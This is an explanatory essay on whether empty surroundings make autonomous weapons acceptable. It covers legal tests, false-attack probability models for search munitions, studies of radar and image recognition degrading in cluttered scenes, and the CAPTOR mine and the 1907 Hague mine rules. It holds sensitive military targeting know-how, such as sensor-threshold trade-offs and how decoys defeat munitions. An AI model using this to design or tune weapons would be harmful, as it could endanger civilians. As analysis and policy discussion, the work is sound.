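# Environmental clutter and the acceptance of autonomous weapons

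## The argument that empty surroundings make automatic attack acceptable

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a human has activated it. Militaries have had such weapons for decades, mostly on warships and at air-defence sites, where they shoot at incoming missiles, rockets and aircraft. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) counted at least 30 states with such defences in service or in development.

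The usual explanation for why states tolerate these weapons is where they operate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, gave this explanation in her foreword to a collection of papers from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, UNODA (2017). She wrote that autonomous systems are already at work in limited environments such as the open seas, generally far from civilian populations. She added that no technical barrier keeps them out of civilian areas, though arguably a normative one does. On this view, such weapons are acceptable in the middle of an ocean but not in a city because the ocean holds far less that they could hit by mistake.

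If states accepted existing automatic weapons because their surroundings were empty, a government would only need to find another empty place to make the case for a new autonomous weapon. That case would be much weaker if states accepted the existing weapons for other reasons, for example because they shoot at missiles rather than people, or because a sailor stands by to switch them off.

### Activation, target profile and supervised mode

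An autonomous weapon's sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, sound, shape, speed or weight. The weapon compares the reading with a general description of the target, called a target profile, and attacks if they match. Activation is the moment after which the weapon needs no further human action to do this.

The Phalanx is a gun that warships carry as a last defence against missiles. An officer activates it by switching it to automatic. Its target profile includes the speed and altitude of an inbound missile, according to *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013). The gun is in supervised mode if the crew watches it and can stop it. Supervision is a weaker check than it sounds, because the gun may have fired before anyone can react. Scharre and Horowitz concede that with such defences generally, the operator may be too late to prevent a wrong engagement but can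 shut the system down before the next one.

The officer never picks out a particular missile. In its discussion paper *Target profiles* (2019), the British non-profit organisation Article 36 says that a gunner with an ordinary artillery piece applies force to a "where and when", while an autonomous weapon applies force to a "what", at a place and time that depend on what its sensors detect.

People disagree about which weapons count as autonomous. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, uses a broad definition. It includes mines, close-in guns like the Phalanx, and some loitering munitions, which fly around an area until they find a target, but excludes missiles that merely lock on to a target someone has already chosen. Scharre and Horowitz thought in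 2015 that any definition covering large numbers of existing weapons was almost certainly wrong, since the worry was about future ones. But explaining why states accepted the weapons they already have requires the broad definition, because the narrow one covers almost none of them.

### Two different things called clutter

Clutter is everything in the area of operation, other than the intended target, that the weapon could attack by mistake or that the attack could harm. Mistaken attacks and incidental harm are separate problems, but they often occur together and are easy to confuse.

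One problem is ambiguous objects, such as merchant ships, friendly aircraft or decoys whose sensor readings resemble the target's. An attack on one of these is a false attack, meaning an attack on something other than a valid target. The other problem is civilian presence, meaning that civilians or civilian objects are close enough for the attack to harm them, whether or not the weapon has identified its target correctly.

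An area without civilians can still contain ambiguous objects. In 1994, two American F-15 pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq after a close visual pass in which they mistook them for Iraqi military helicopters. Schmitt and Thurnher cite the incident as an example of human error. Keeping airliners out of the area would not have prevented it, because the ambiguous aircraft were friendly. An enemy can create the same problem more cheaply by placing dummy tanks in an empty desert, though a mistaken attack there may waste only the munition.

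An attack can also endanger civilians when the target is correctly identified. Schmitt and Thurnher discuss an attack on a command post that the attacker expects to kill five civilians because they are near it. Similarly, if an army puts an air-defence radar on the roof of a block of flats, a weapon that homes in on radars could identify it perfectly and still kill the families underneath.

The two kinds of clutter overlap when the ambiguous object has civilians in it. In an example from the ICRC, an autonomous weapon meant to strike utility trucks taken over by enemy soldiers could just as easily strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. A merchant ship with a crew aboard is a similar case, which is probably why discussions of the sea tend to treat clutter as one category.

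The risk of attacking the wrong object should be considered separately from the risk of harming civilians near a real target, because the two have different remedies. A better sensor or a narrower target profile reduces the number of ambiguous objects, but it doesn't protect a family living beneath a rooftop radar. A smaller warhead may help that family without preventing the weapon from striking the wrong roof.

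How cluttered a place is therefore depends on which weapon is used there. A typical anti-personnel mine has a target profile of "anything heavier than about 10 kilograms", so other people, animals and vehicles all count as ambiguous objects. An anti-vehicle mine with a threshold of 150 kilograms would encounter far fewer of them in the same field. Article 36 describes a weapon with a much more specific profile, which recognises the acoustic signatures of individual enemy ships. For that weapon, a busy shipping lane might contain hardly any ambiguous objects. Article 36 concludes that cruder profiles may need stricter control over where the weapon operates. The longer a weapon is active and the more different things it encounters, the more likely it is that something unintended will match its profile.

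Armies also have a purely military reason to avoid using autonomous weapons around ambiguous objects. If a weapon attacks only once and cannot tell the engine heat of a tank from that of a lorry, every extra lorry in the area lowers the chance that it hits a tank. Even an army with no interest in civilians would prefer to use such a weapon in an area without other vehicles. So a military that holds back an autonomous weapon in crowded surroundings is not necessarily doing so out of concern for civilians.

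### The argument step by step

Written out as premises and a conclusion, the case for empty surroundings goes roughly like this:

1. An autonomous weapon attacks whatever matches its target profile, and things other than the intended target can match it.
2. The weapon can do wrong in two ways: by a false attack on an ambiguous object, or by harming civilians near a genuine target.
3. Some places hold neither ambiguous objects nor civilians for as long as the weapon is active.
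4. A commander can know this before activation, and can confine the weapon to that place and that time.
5. Therefore automatic attack is acceptable in such a place, even if the weapon is bad at telling one thing from another.

People who make this argument usually also claim that states accepted their existing autonomous weapons because those weapons operate in empty surroundings. The argument could be sound even if it played no part in any navy's decision to buy such a weapon.

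The sea is the standard example of an empty place, though some dispute that it is empty. Even if it is empty on a given morning, someone must establish that. Certification of an environment is a decision by an identifiable person or body that a place and time are clear enough for autonomous attack. The argument requires such a decision, even when nobody calls it certification. The ICRC sets a demanding standard for the person who makes it. At activation, the user must judge every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and period of operation, and must allow for foreseeable changes, such as a fishing boat arriving three hours later.

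The premise about the two ways of doing wrong is also open to dispute, at least for weapons that attack people. Even if every villager has been removed from a valley, the enemy soldiers who remain can still surrender or fall wounded, at which point the law protects them. Under the definitions above, such a soldier becomes an ambiguous object, and no one could have cleared him from the area in advance because he became one only seconds ago. Article 36 makes this point against relying on control of the surroundings. It also objects morally to reducing people, including soldiers, to sensor data and killing them on that basis, an objection that emptying the area does not answer.

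### The legal version

Three rules of the law of war bear on the argument. Distinction requires an attacker to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule of precautions requires those who plan or carry out an attack to take care to spare civilians, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

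Distinction is harder to apply when objects are ambiguous, and proportionality when civilians are present. Precautions are difficult with any weapon whose attack nobody can cancel. All of these difficulties are smaller in a place with no civilians or civilian objects, which is why empty surroundings appeal to lawyers.

Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, then both at the US Naval War College, made the best-known legal case for this argument. They were answering the campaign group Human Rights Watch, which had called in 2012 for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, partly because it said such weapons could not tell soldiers from civilians. Schmitt and Thurnher reply that this objection confuses whether a weapon is unlawful in itself, as biological weapons are, with whether someone uses a lawful weapon unlawfully, as when a soldier shoots a prisoner with an ordinary rifle. A weapon that cannot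 tell soldiers from civilians is unlawful in itself only if it would put civilians at excessive risk in all circumstances. They say such a weapon could sometimes be used without that risk, because "not all battlespaces contain civilians or civilian objects."

They argue that a weapon completely unable to distinguish military targets from civilians would be lawful against a tank formation in a remote part of the desert, or when used by warships on the high seas far from navigation routes. The same weapon would be unlawful on a road that carries both military and civilian traffic. As a precedent, they cite the Scud, the inaccurate missile that Iraq fired in the Gulf War of 1990–91. A Scud could be lawful against troops in open desert. It was unlawful when fired towards a city, even though the city contained military targets, because it could not reliably hit any of them.

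A test that only asked whether a weapon was "lawful somewhere" would allow nearly any weapon, since one can nearly always imagine using it in an empty desert. Schmitt and Thurnher avoid this by tying the test to the weapon's intended use. An autonomous anti-personnel weapon designed for cities is unlawful in itself if it cannot tell civilians from combatants, even if it could be used lawfully in a desert. A weapon that cannot tell them apart passes if a military plans to use it only where there are no civilians. But its range and endurance, or its programming, must limit it geographically so that it does not wander into places where civilians are. They add that it "arguably" needs a time limit as well, since few areas are always completely free of civilians.

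The ICRC's test sounds stricter because it requires that lawful use be possible in all the normal or expected circumstances of the weapon's use. In practice, how much the two tests differ depends on what a state records as the intended use. States settle this in the legal review, where they check before adopting a weapon that they can use it lawfully in those circumstances. The same weapon may pass if its intended use is recorded as "open ocean" but fail if it is recorded as "coastal waters".

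That places a heavy responsibility on whoever has to keep the weapon in the ocean. At an expert meeting recorded in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014), some participants argued that these weapons can comply with the law when they perform simple tasks in predictable environments. Others replied that it would be difficult to ensure that militaries used them only there. Schmitt and Thurnher's limits on range and endurance are only a partial answer, because they do not restrict where the commander launches the missile.

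### Rival explanations

The autonomous weapons that states have tolerated share several features besides empty surroundings. In 2014 the ICRC found that they tended to be fixed in place, to operate in mostly unpopulated and fairly simple and predictable environments, and to attack military objects rather than personnel. Its 2026 account of current practice is similar and adds live supervision. Any of these features might explain why states have tolerated the weapons.

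According to Scharre and Horowitz, the supervised defences attack only objects, namely missiles, rockets and aircraft. A missile cannot surrender, and few people feel that attacking one raises concerns about dignity. But aircraft usually have people in them, so the distinction between attacking objects and attacking people is less clear than it looks.

In *Increasing complexity*, a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, Kayser and Pletsch (2023) ask why the Phalanx and its Dutch counterpart, the Goalkeeper, raised so much less concern than newer weapons. Their first reason is that the guns are static, so the user knows roughly where force will occur. The ships carrying the guns move, but the guns stay with their crew. The second reason is that the user is on the spot and notices when circumstances change. The third is that the target profile is simple, so the user can understand what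 might trigger an attack. Kayser and Pletsch do not list an absence of civilians. They care whether the operator understands the surroundings, which is possible even in a crowded place.

Limits on how long a weapon operates may also make automatic attack acceptable. Neil Davison, an ICRC adviser who wrote the legal chapter of the UNODA collection, lists them among the ways humans control missile and rocket defences, along with limits on targets and area and the ability to switch the weapon off. Both his list and Scharre and Horowitz's include supervision.

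The last rival explanation for the acceptance of automatic attack is the speed of incoming threats. Scharre and Horowitz say that militaries have used supervised autonomy where the time to react is so short that a human could not approve each shot and still defend effectively. If that is the reason, automatic attack was accepted out of necessity, because a captain has no workable slower option when a missile is seconds from the ship, and the number of fishing boats nearby is secondary.

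These explanations lead to different expectations about cases that nobody has yet looked at:

| What made the weapon acceptable | What one should then find |
|---|---|
| Little clutter | States restrict the same weapon when it moves somewhere crowded |
| It attacks objects, not people | States refuse automatic fire at people even on empty ground |
| It defends a fixed place or a ship | States refuse a roaming weapon even in open ocean |
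| It runs for short periods | States object to a long-lived weapon even in a quiet place |
| A human supervises it | States refuse a weapon that nobody can stop, wherever it is |
| The threat is too fast for humans | States keep a human decision against slow targets, even in clear surroundings |

A ship's gun shooting at missiles in mid-ocean is useless as a test, because it is acceptable under every row of the table. A more informative case is the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition that searches a wide area for enemy radars and attacks them without human supervision. In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz believed it was the only weapon of its type in operation. Because it also defends no ship or base, neither defence nor supervision can be necessary for a state to field an autonomous weapon. It does attack objects rather than people, and the ICRC regards military radars as relatively easy to tell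 from civilian ones. The Harpy therefore fits the clutter explanation as far as ambiguous objects are concerned, but civilians may still be present, because a radar can stand anywhere.

Two kinds of case would separate the effect of clutter from rival explanations more clearly. In the first, a military uses the same weapon in a clear setting and a crowded one, but allows automatic attack only in the clear one. The target, the crew and the speed of the threat then stay roughly constant while the surroundings change, although a weapon that moves from ship to shore may also get new ammunition and new rules. In the second, a state refuses to allow automatic attack in a clear setting, which would show that empty surroundings were not enough to make it acceptable. A state permitting automatic attack in a crowded setting would also be evidence that empty surroundings were not necessary.

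This argument depends on what counts as acceptance. A state may buy a weapon, its lawyers may approve it and outsiders may raise no objection, even if no commander ever switches it to automatic. Orders that permit the automatic mode in one place and forbid it in another are better evidence of acceptance than a purchase, because they record a decision about where the mode may be used.

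## Calculating how often clutter leads to a mistaken attack

Calculation can help determine whether a place is empty enough for automatic attack. In the early 2000s, engineers at the US Air Force Institute of Technology did such calculations for wide-area search munitions, which American military laboratories were then developing. These munitions are small flying weapons that search an area by themselves for a type of target, such as a missile launcher, and attack whatever they recognise as one. Each can attack only once, so a false attack also uses up the munition.

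### The chance of at least one mistake

The simplest version of the calculation uses three quantities: the area the weapon searches, A, in square kilometres; the false-target density, d, which is the number of ambiguous objects per square kilometre; and the probability, f, that the weapon mistakes an ambiguous object for a target each time it encounters one. *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* (Jacques, 2002) bases its calculation on these quantities.

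Suppose the ambiguous objects lie scattered at random, each independently of the others. Cut the area into n patches, so small that none holds more than one object. A patch holds an ambiguous object with probability dA/n, so the weapon makes a mistake there with probability dfA/n. To get through the whole area without a mistake it must get through every patch, which has probability (1 − dfA/n) multiplied by itself n times. As the patches shrink, this product approaches exp(−dfA), which means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power −dfA. Therefore:

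chance of at least one false report = 1 − exp(−dfA)

The formula counts reports rather than attacks because it describes a weapon that would keep searching after each mistake. The product dfA is the expected number of mistakes. When dfA is small, it nearly equals the chance of at least one mistake.

In an example with invented figures, a weapon searches 50 square kilometres and mistakes one ambiguous object in a hundred for a target, so f = 0.01. Jacques also uses an area of 50 square kilometres.

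| Ambiguous objects per square km (d) | Expected number in the whole area | Chance of at least one false report | f that would keep the chance at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.01 |
| 1 | 50 | 39% | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 5,000 | nearly 100% | 0.000001 |

A density of 100 objects per square kilometre is one per hectare, and many towns have more parked cars than that. To make mistakes as rarely at that density as in the emptiest setting, the weapon would have to improve from one mistake per hundred objects to one per million. This calculation supports using autonomous weapons in empty surroundings, because a sensor that is accurate enough for a desert can be useless in a town even if its error rate per object is the same in both.

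The formula also supports a rival explanation. Density, error rate and area enter it only as a product, so cutting the area to a hundredth lowers the risk as much as moving to a place a hundred times emptier. At d = 1, searching half a square kilometre instead of 50 brings the risk back to 0.5%. A military that keeps its weapons' flights very short could therefore tolerate a fairly crowded place, and an outsider who saw only the low rate of mistaken attacks could not tell whether it came from short flights or empty surroundings.

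The chance of a false report also grows with the number of launches. If one weapon has a 0.5% chance of making a false report, then after a hundred launches over separate stretches of equally empty desert, the chance that at least one weapon has made one is 39%, the same as for a single weapon at d = 1.

### One real target and only one attack

A munition that can attack only once stops searching after a mistaken attack. In *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005) analyse the case where the area also contains one real target, equally likely to be anywhere in it. The weapon recognises this target with probability p when it reaches it.

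Say it gets there after searching an area a. It must arrive without having spent itself on something else, which has probability exp(−dfa). Averaging this over every possible position of the target, from a = 0 to a = A, and multiplying by p gives:

chance of attacking the real target = p × (1 − exp(−dfA)) / (dfA)

The weapon ends its flight without attacking if it makes no mistake over the whole area and also fails to recognise the target. The probability of this is (1 − p) × exp(−dfA). In all remaining cases it makes a false attack.

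With p = 0.9 and the same invented figures, the weapon at d = 1 attacks the real target in about 71% of flights and something else in about 23%. The 23% is lower than the 39% in the table because some weapons attack the real target before they reach an object they would have mistaken for it. At d = 0.01, the weapon attacks the target in 90% of flights and something else in 0.3%. At d = 100, it attacks the target in fewer than 2% of flights and something else in 98%.

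Jacques found that the chance of success over 50 square kilometres begins to drop rapidly once df exceeds 0.01 per square kilometre, or d = 1 when f = 0.01. He adds that earlier analyses had shown the rate of false attacks to be the most critical factor in whether such munitions succeed. At d = 100, military and humanitarian reasons both favour avoiding clutter, but around d = 1 they diverge. A 71% chance of destroying a missile launcher may be good enough for a cheap munition, so the only reason to reject it would be concern about the 23% that hit something else.

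### The cost of a choosier weapon

Designers can reduce f by requiring a closer match before the weapon attacks, but the weapon then misses more real targets. Kish and colleagues describe this trade-off with a single number, c, which represents the quality of the sensor and its software. The odds that the weapon recognises a real target are c times the odds that it attacks an ambiguous object.

In their examples, c is 100. If a designer sets such a weapon to recognise 90% of real targets, it mistakes about 8% of ambiguous objects for targets, far more than the 1% in the invented example. If stricter matching alone lowers f to 0.01, the weapon recognises only about half of real targets, and at f = 0.0001 it recognises only about 1%. Keeping recognition at 90% with f = 0.0001 would take a c of about 90,000. The lower rows of the table therefore require a much better sensor, because adjusting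 the existing one would make it miss too many real targets.

Kish and colleagues treat the choice as an optimisation problem in which they maximise the chance of attacking the target while keeping the chance of a false attack below a cap. In one example the munition passes about 25 ambiguous objects. Without a cap, the best setting gives a 54% chance of attacking the target and a 32% chance of a false attack. Capping the chance of a false attack at 20% reduces the chance of attacking the target only to 48%. They call a low rate of false attacks "crucial for making autonomous operation acceptable to the war fighter". However, the designer or mission planner must choose the cap, because the mathematics does not determine it, and could choose 0.5% as readily as 20%.

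Kish and colleagues also let the weapon change its setting during the flight, which improves the results by at most 3.4%. If nobody imposes a cap, the best plan is to become less selective as the search goes on. Near the end, the weapon has few chances left to find a real target, so little is lost by attacking something doubtful. They call this a "go for broke" tactic. It makes sense for someone who wants to hit a launcher and sees a wasted munition as the only harm from an error, but it is alarming for anyone living at the far end of the search area, where the weapon is least selective.

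### Where the assumptions break down

The formulas require values for d and f, which Kish and colleagues would take from intelligence about the enemy's forces and from the sensor's specification. *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic* (Rosario, 2007), a thesis from the same institute, describes the intelligence needed for d as readily available. That seems optimistic, because intelligence about the enemy's forces covers the enemy's vehicles, while many of the lorries and buses that a weapon might confuse with them belong to other people and move every day.

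An average density can also mislead. Suppose that a region has an average of one ambiguous object per square kilometre, but 99 of every 100 search areas are empty and the other has 100 per square kilometre because it contains a large lorry depot. A weapon sent to one of these areas at random has about a 1% chance of making a false report, compared with the 39% that the formula gives for the average density. In the area with the depot, a false report is nearly certain, so the commander needs to know the density of the specific search area on the day the weapon is used.

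The weapon's mistakes are also correlated. Jacques gives an example with three kinds of ambiguous object. The munition mistakes 5% of the most common kind for targets, 10% of another and 20% of the third, for an overall rate of 10%. If one munition has already mistaken an unknown object for a target, the object probably belongs to a kind that is easy to mistake, so the chance that a second munition also mistakes it for a target rises to 14.5%.

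This weakens the safeguard of letting a munition attack only when a second one agrees. If errors were independent, requiring agreement would square f, turning one mistake in ten into one in a hundred. On that assumption, cooperation raised the chance of success for a pair of munitions with powerful warheads from 20% to 49% in the worst clutter Jacques tried. In the example with three kinds of object, both munitions err 1.45% of the time, rather than the 1% expected from independent errors. The gap could be much wider in practice, since two munitions with the same software on the same path also see the object from the same angle. Jacques recommends sending them in from different directions.

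An enemy can deliberately violate the assumptions by building decoys, which are designed to fool the weapon, whereas objects that are ambiguous by accident fool it only occasionally. If the enemy places ten decoys in the nearly empty desert of the first row, and each has a 50% chance of fooling the weapon, the chance of at least one false report rises from 0.5% to 99.9%. The chance that a single-shot weapon attacks the real target falls from 90% to about 16%.

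The most important assumption for clutter is that f stays the same from place to place. Jacques treats f as a property of the sensor and its software, and represents the surroundings with d. In his example, a munition looking for a Scud launcher in the desert will make far fewer false attacks than one looking for a command van around a motorway junction, partly because the junction has more vans. But a background of walls and trees may also make any one van harder to tell from a command van. If a move from desert to farmland raised d from 0.01 to 1 and f from 0.01 to 0.1, the chance of a false report would rise from 0.5% to 99%, compared with 39% if only the density changed.

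### Measuring clutter in sensor data

Engineers have tried for decades to put a number on how confusing a background is. To them, clutter usually means whatever in the sensor data is not the target, including rocks, waves and cloud edges that nobody could call an ambiguous object in its own right. Their commonest measure is the signal-to-clutter ratio. For an infrared image, Sevim and Töreyin (2026), in *SCR-Guided Difficulty-Aware Optimization for Infrared Small Target Detection*, calculate it like this:

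signal-to-clutter ratio = |average brightness of the target − average brightness around it| / standard deviation of the brightness around it

If a target has an average brightness of 120, and a ring of background around it averages 100 with a standard deviation of 10, the ratio is (120 − 100) / 10 = 2. A target's ratio is high against a plain sky and low against broken cloud.

Sevim and Töreyin were training software to find targets a few pixels wide, and they sorted their test results by this ratio. On one public set of images, an existing detector found 78% of targets with a ratio below 1, 69% of those between 1 and 2, and nearly all of those at 8 or above. The ratio is a fair guide to missed targets but a poor guide to false alarms, which were most frequent at middle ratios. The detector wrongly flagged 33 pixels per million in images with a ratio between 2 and 4, compared with 13 in images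 below 1 and 6 in images at 8 or above. False alarms also peaked in the middle on a second set of images.

The likely reason is that the ratio describes only the target and its immediate surroundings, while a false alarm can come from anywhere in the picture. For the same reason, nobody can calculate the ratio for a scene that has no target or whose target hasn't been found yet, which is the kind of scene a commander faces when deciding whether to activate a search weapon. *Enhancing Evaluation Methods for Infrared Small-Target Detection in Real-world Scenarios* (2023) also argues that the common form of the ratio does not correctly reflect how well a detector can detect targets.

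Other measures describe how complex an image is. In an early test, Clark and Velten's *Image characterization for automatic target recognition algorithm evaluations* (1991) compared nine image measures with the performance of two recognition programs. The best measure was the difference between target and background in entropy, which is roughly the disorder of the pixels. Its correlation with detection reached 0.60 at most, which would account for a little over a third of the variation. *Signal to clutter measurement and ATR performance* (1998) noted that engineers had tested recognition programs for more than twenty years while grading the difficulty of their test images only coarsely, by the weather and the state of the target.

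Clutter measures are better at predicting how people perform. In *Target acquisition and false alarms in clutter*, the detection results of experienced observers correlated strongly with the signal-to-clutter ratio. Bondžulić, Bujaković and Mihajlović (2023), in *Image clutter metrics and target acquisition performance*, report correlations of up to 90% between the best measures and human results on one public set of images. But people and software may make different mistakes, so a measure that predicts how long a gunner takes to find a tank may be of little use in predicting what an autonomous weapon would attack.

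Researchers sort recognition tests by type, partly because they lack a good number to use instead. Under standard operating conditions, the test images were taken in much the same conditions as the training images. Under extended operating conditions, something important has changed, such as the viewing angle, the sensor settings or the scene. The difference between the two results shows how much f, or something close to it, depends on where the weapon is.

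### Recognition outside the training conditions

The most direct recent tests use synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image of the ground from echoes collected along a flight path and works at night and through cloud. For years, researchers mostly tested on MSTAR, a set of American images from the 1990s that shows ten military vehicles, largely on one grass field. Software now scores about 99% on it. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test, which compared ten recognition methods on radar images taken from a drone of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene.

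When training and test images came from the same mix of scenes, the best method identified the vehicle type correctly 96.4% of the time. Liu and colleagues then trained the methods on the two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested them in a city, a factory and a wood. The best score was 33.6%, and the method that had scored 96.4% fell to 19.5%. Random guessing would score 2.5%. Switching to a different radar frequency band lowered accuracy much less, with a best score of 89.2%. Liu and colleagues found no good way to correct for changes of scene or viewing angle.

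In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) rules out the possibility that the fall was partly due to the simple scenes supplying fewer training images. A network he trained on the simple scenes scored 96.8% on fresh images from those scenes and 22.8% on the cluttered ones.

Shaya also found a reason for the fall. He blanked out the vehicle in every image, then trained and tested the network on the background that remained. It still identified the right vehicle 73% of the time on MSTAR, where only a thin frame of background was left, and 63% of the time on the newer images, with all five scenes in both training and testing. The network could therefore have reached much of its high score using the background alone, because each type of vehicle tended to appear against its own patch of ground.

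This shortcut lowers accuracy in new scenes. When Shaya hid everything but the vehicle, the network's accuracy in the cluttered scenes rose from 22.8% to 30.8%. That is still very low, so the background explains only part of the problem. A larger model that other researchers had trained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background even more and performed no better when the scene changed. The survey *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) similarly attributes failures across the field to software learning correlations that hold within one set of images but not outside it.

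These percentages are not values of f, because the networks had to choose among vehicle types they knew and were not tested on whether a bystander's van was a target. Software that gets worse in clutter might also fail by missing more targets, which would waste flights without adding false attacks. Liu and colleagues kept the vehicles well apart, so the clutter in their scenes was buildings and trees rather than other traffic. The tests do show that a recognition rate measured in a bare landscape is no guide to the rate in a built-up one, so a legal review that used the first figure in place of the second would be relying on the wrong number.

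Another of Shaya's experiments comes closer to measuring false attacks. He trained a network on 30 vehicle types seen from the same angle as the test images, and on ten types seen only from an angle 45 degrees away. The network did reasonably well on the 30 types, but it recognised the other ten only 9% of the time and confidently gave about 90% of their images the name of one of the 30. Shaya suggests passing such images to a human analyst whenever the angle is far from any in the training data. An autonomous weapon has no analyst to consult after activation, so the equivalent rule would be to hold fire.

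To hold fire when it should, a weapon must detect when conditions exceed what it can handle, and its own confidence is a poor guide to that. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, studied radar detectors whose clutter changes after training. A well-calibrated detector that is 90% confident on average should be right about 90% of the time. When the clutter changes, detectors tend to stay confident as they become less accurate, so their average confidence overstates their performance. Comparing two detectors doesn't reliably expose the problem either, because detectors trained on the same data can make the same mistakes. Zang and colleagues instead compare the overall pattern of a detector's outputs with the mix of targets and clutter in its training data. On measured radar data, this method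 estimated performance better than existing methods did. It would probably be less accurate where the true mix has also changed, as when a weapon moves from a battlefield full of tanks to a district with hardly any.

Ordinary camera images raise the same difficulty. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested eight families of detection software trained on civilian pictures. They used 3,316 new frames from military sites in France and Norway, some with snow, rain or trees in the way. The software had to find people and vehicles, but did not have to tell a tank from a car. The best model scored close to 30% on average precision, which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right and has a maximum of 100%. Extra training on civilian drone footage improved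 results on views from the air but worsened them on views from the ground. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that software for military use still needs training on military images, but they tested no model with such training and so did not measure how much it would help.

### Civilians near the right target

All of these formulas and tests count an attack on the real target as a success. Jacques includes civilian vehicles, but only as objects the munition may attack by mistake. The calculation does not include people near the launcher.

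A weapon with a perfect sensor (f = 0) would never make a false attack, at any density of ambiguous objects, and with p = 0.9 it would attack the launcher on nine flights out of ten. If its warhead kills people within 20 metres, it covers about 1,260 square metres. In a district with 5,000 inhabitants per square kilometre, spread evenly and out in the open, about six people would be inside that area. The number depends on the warhead, walls, the time of day and how many people live there, which American planners estimate from population tables.

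## Deep-water mines and the case for starting at sea

From 1979 the US Navy had the Mark 60 CAPTOR (short for "encapsulated torpedo"), which could wait in deep water and attack submarines with nobody watching it. A moored container released a torpedo when a passing submarine matched a stored signature. Few weapons better fit the argument for using autonomous weapons in empty surroundings, because hardly anything except naval submarines travels deep under the ocean.

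### How CAPTOR found a submarine

Aircraft or submarines laid the mines in a barrier pattern, according to Military Periscope, a defence reference service. As each container sank, it lowered an anchor to the sea floor, then floated upright at a preset depth. Each mine contained a Mark 46 torpedo, a threat analyser and a library of acoustic signatures, the characteristic sounds that vessels make, and could attack without further human action.

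The mine's sonar was passive, so it picked up sound without sending any out. The VP-4 Association's *Mk 60 CAPTOR mine* says the weapon had enough computing power to tell a ship's signature from a submarine's. When an enemy submarine passed close by, the mine released the torpedo, which followed the sound to the hull and exploded. The torpedo was modified to attack only submerged targets, so a ship the analyser mistook for a submarine still had some protection.

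A US patent for a weapon of the same type, *Encapsulated torpedo mine weapon system*, describes a further check. Once the passive sonar has picked up a possible target, an active sonar sends out pulses and detects any echoes. Its beam is shaped to favour submerged objects over those on the surface.

Ambiguous objects were therefore scarce for two reasons. Ships didn't fit the target profile, however many passed overhead, and very few civilian craft matched it. In *When Robots Rule the Waves?*, the philosophers Robert Sparrow and George Lucas (2016) note that few civilian submarines are as large as military ones or sound like them, and that those few work mostly around oil rigs and undersea cables. The same patch of ocean would be badly cluttered for a mine that attacked ships.

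### What the sensors could not show

A submarine's sound can reveal its class without showing who owns it. Russia has sold its Kilo-class submarines to several navies, so a mine that recognised only the class could not distinguish an enemy's boat from a neutral's. The navy that laid the mines also had to keep its own and allied submarines away from them.

Information about later changes could not reach the mine, either. In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies in the Maritime Environment*, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2015) notes that nobody updates the signatures in such a weapon after laying it. UNIDIR also warns that political aims may shift, or the war may end, during a long underwater mission.

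The formula for search munitions can be adapted to show why time matters so much here. A search munition flies over ambiguous objects, whereas a moored mine stays put and they come to it, so time takes the place of area. If r ambiguous objects pass within range each day on average, at random and independently, and the mine mistakes each for a target with probability f, then over T days:

chance of at least one false attack = 1 − exp(−rfT)

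Suppose, with invented figures, that a mine lies in nearly empty water where a neutral submarine passes once every hundred days on average, and that the mine would attack half of them. If no enemy submarine comes first and uses up the torpedo, the chance of a false attack is about 5% after ten days and 63% after two hundred.

An armistice would make the figures worse even if traffic did not increase. If the former enemy's submarines pass once every ten days on average and the mine recognises 90% of them, the chance that it attacks one within ten days of the armistice is 59%. Such an attack would have been legitimate before the armistice. Unless the mine switches itself off in time, whoever certifies a stretch of deep water as clear is therefore also predicting whether the war will continue.

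### Contact mines and the rules of 1907

An ordinary contact mine explodes when a vessel strikes it. Its target profile includes warships, ferries and trawlers, and UNIDIR notes that once the mine is laid, nobody controls where it is, when it explodes or which vessel sets it off. States agreed on limits to these mines in the 1907 Hague Convention on automatic submarine contact mines.

The convention bans drifting contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose. States may not lay contact mines off an enemy's coast and ports solely to intercept commercial shipping. When they use anchored mines, they must take every possible precaution to protect peaceful shipping. If they stop watching a minefield, they must announce the danger zone as soon as military needs allow. After the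 war, each side must do its utmost to remove its mines.

None of these rules requires anyone to confirm that the water is empty. Publishing a danger zone may keep ships out, since captains who hear of it will steer elsewhere, much as a fence and signs keep people out of a minefield on land. The other rules mainly limit how far a mine can stray and how long it stays dangerous.

States may have applied the one-hour rule in mid-ocean, as well as in harbour approaches, because a drifting mine can float from an empty place into a busy one. If so, clutter was still their worry, even though they seem to have refused an automatic weapon in clear surroundings. Sparrow and Lucas offer another reading, that the rule protects freedom of navigation. They observe that the chance of a given mine hitting a given ship is tiny, which does not seem to weaken the case for the ban.

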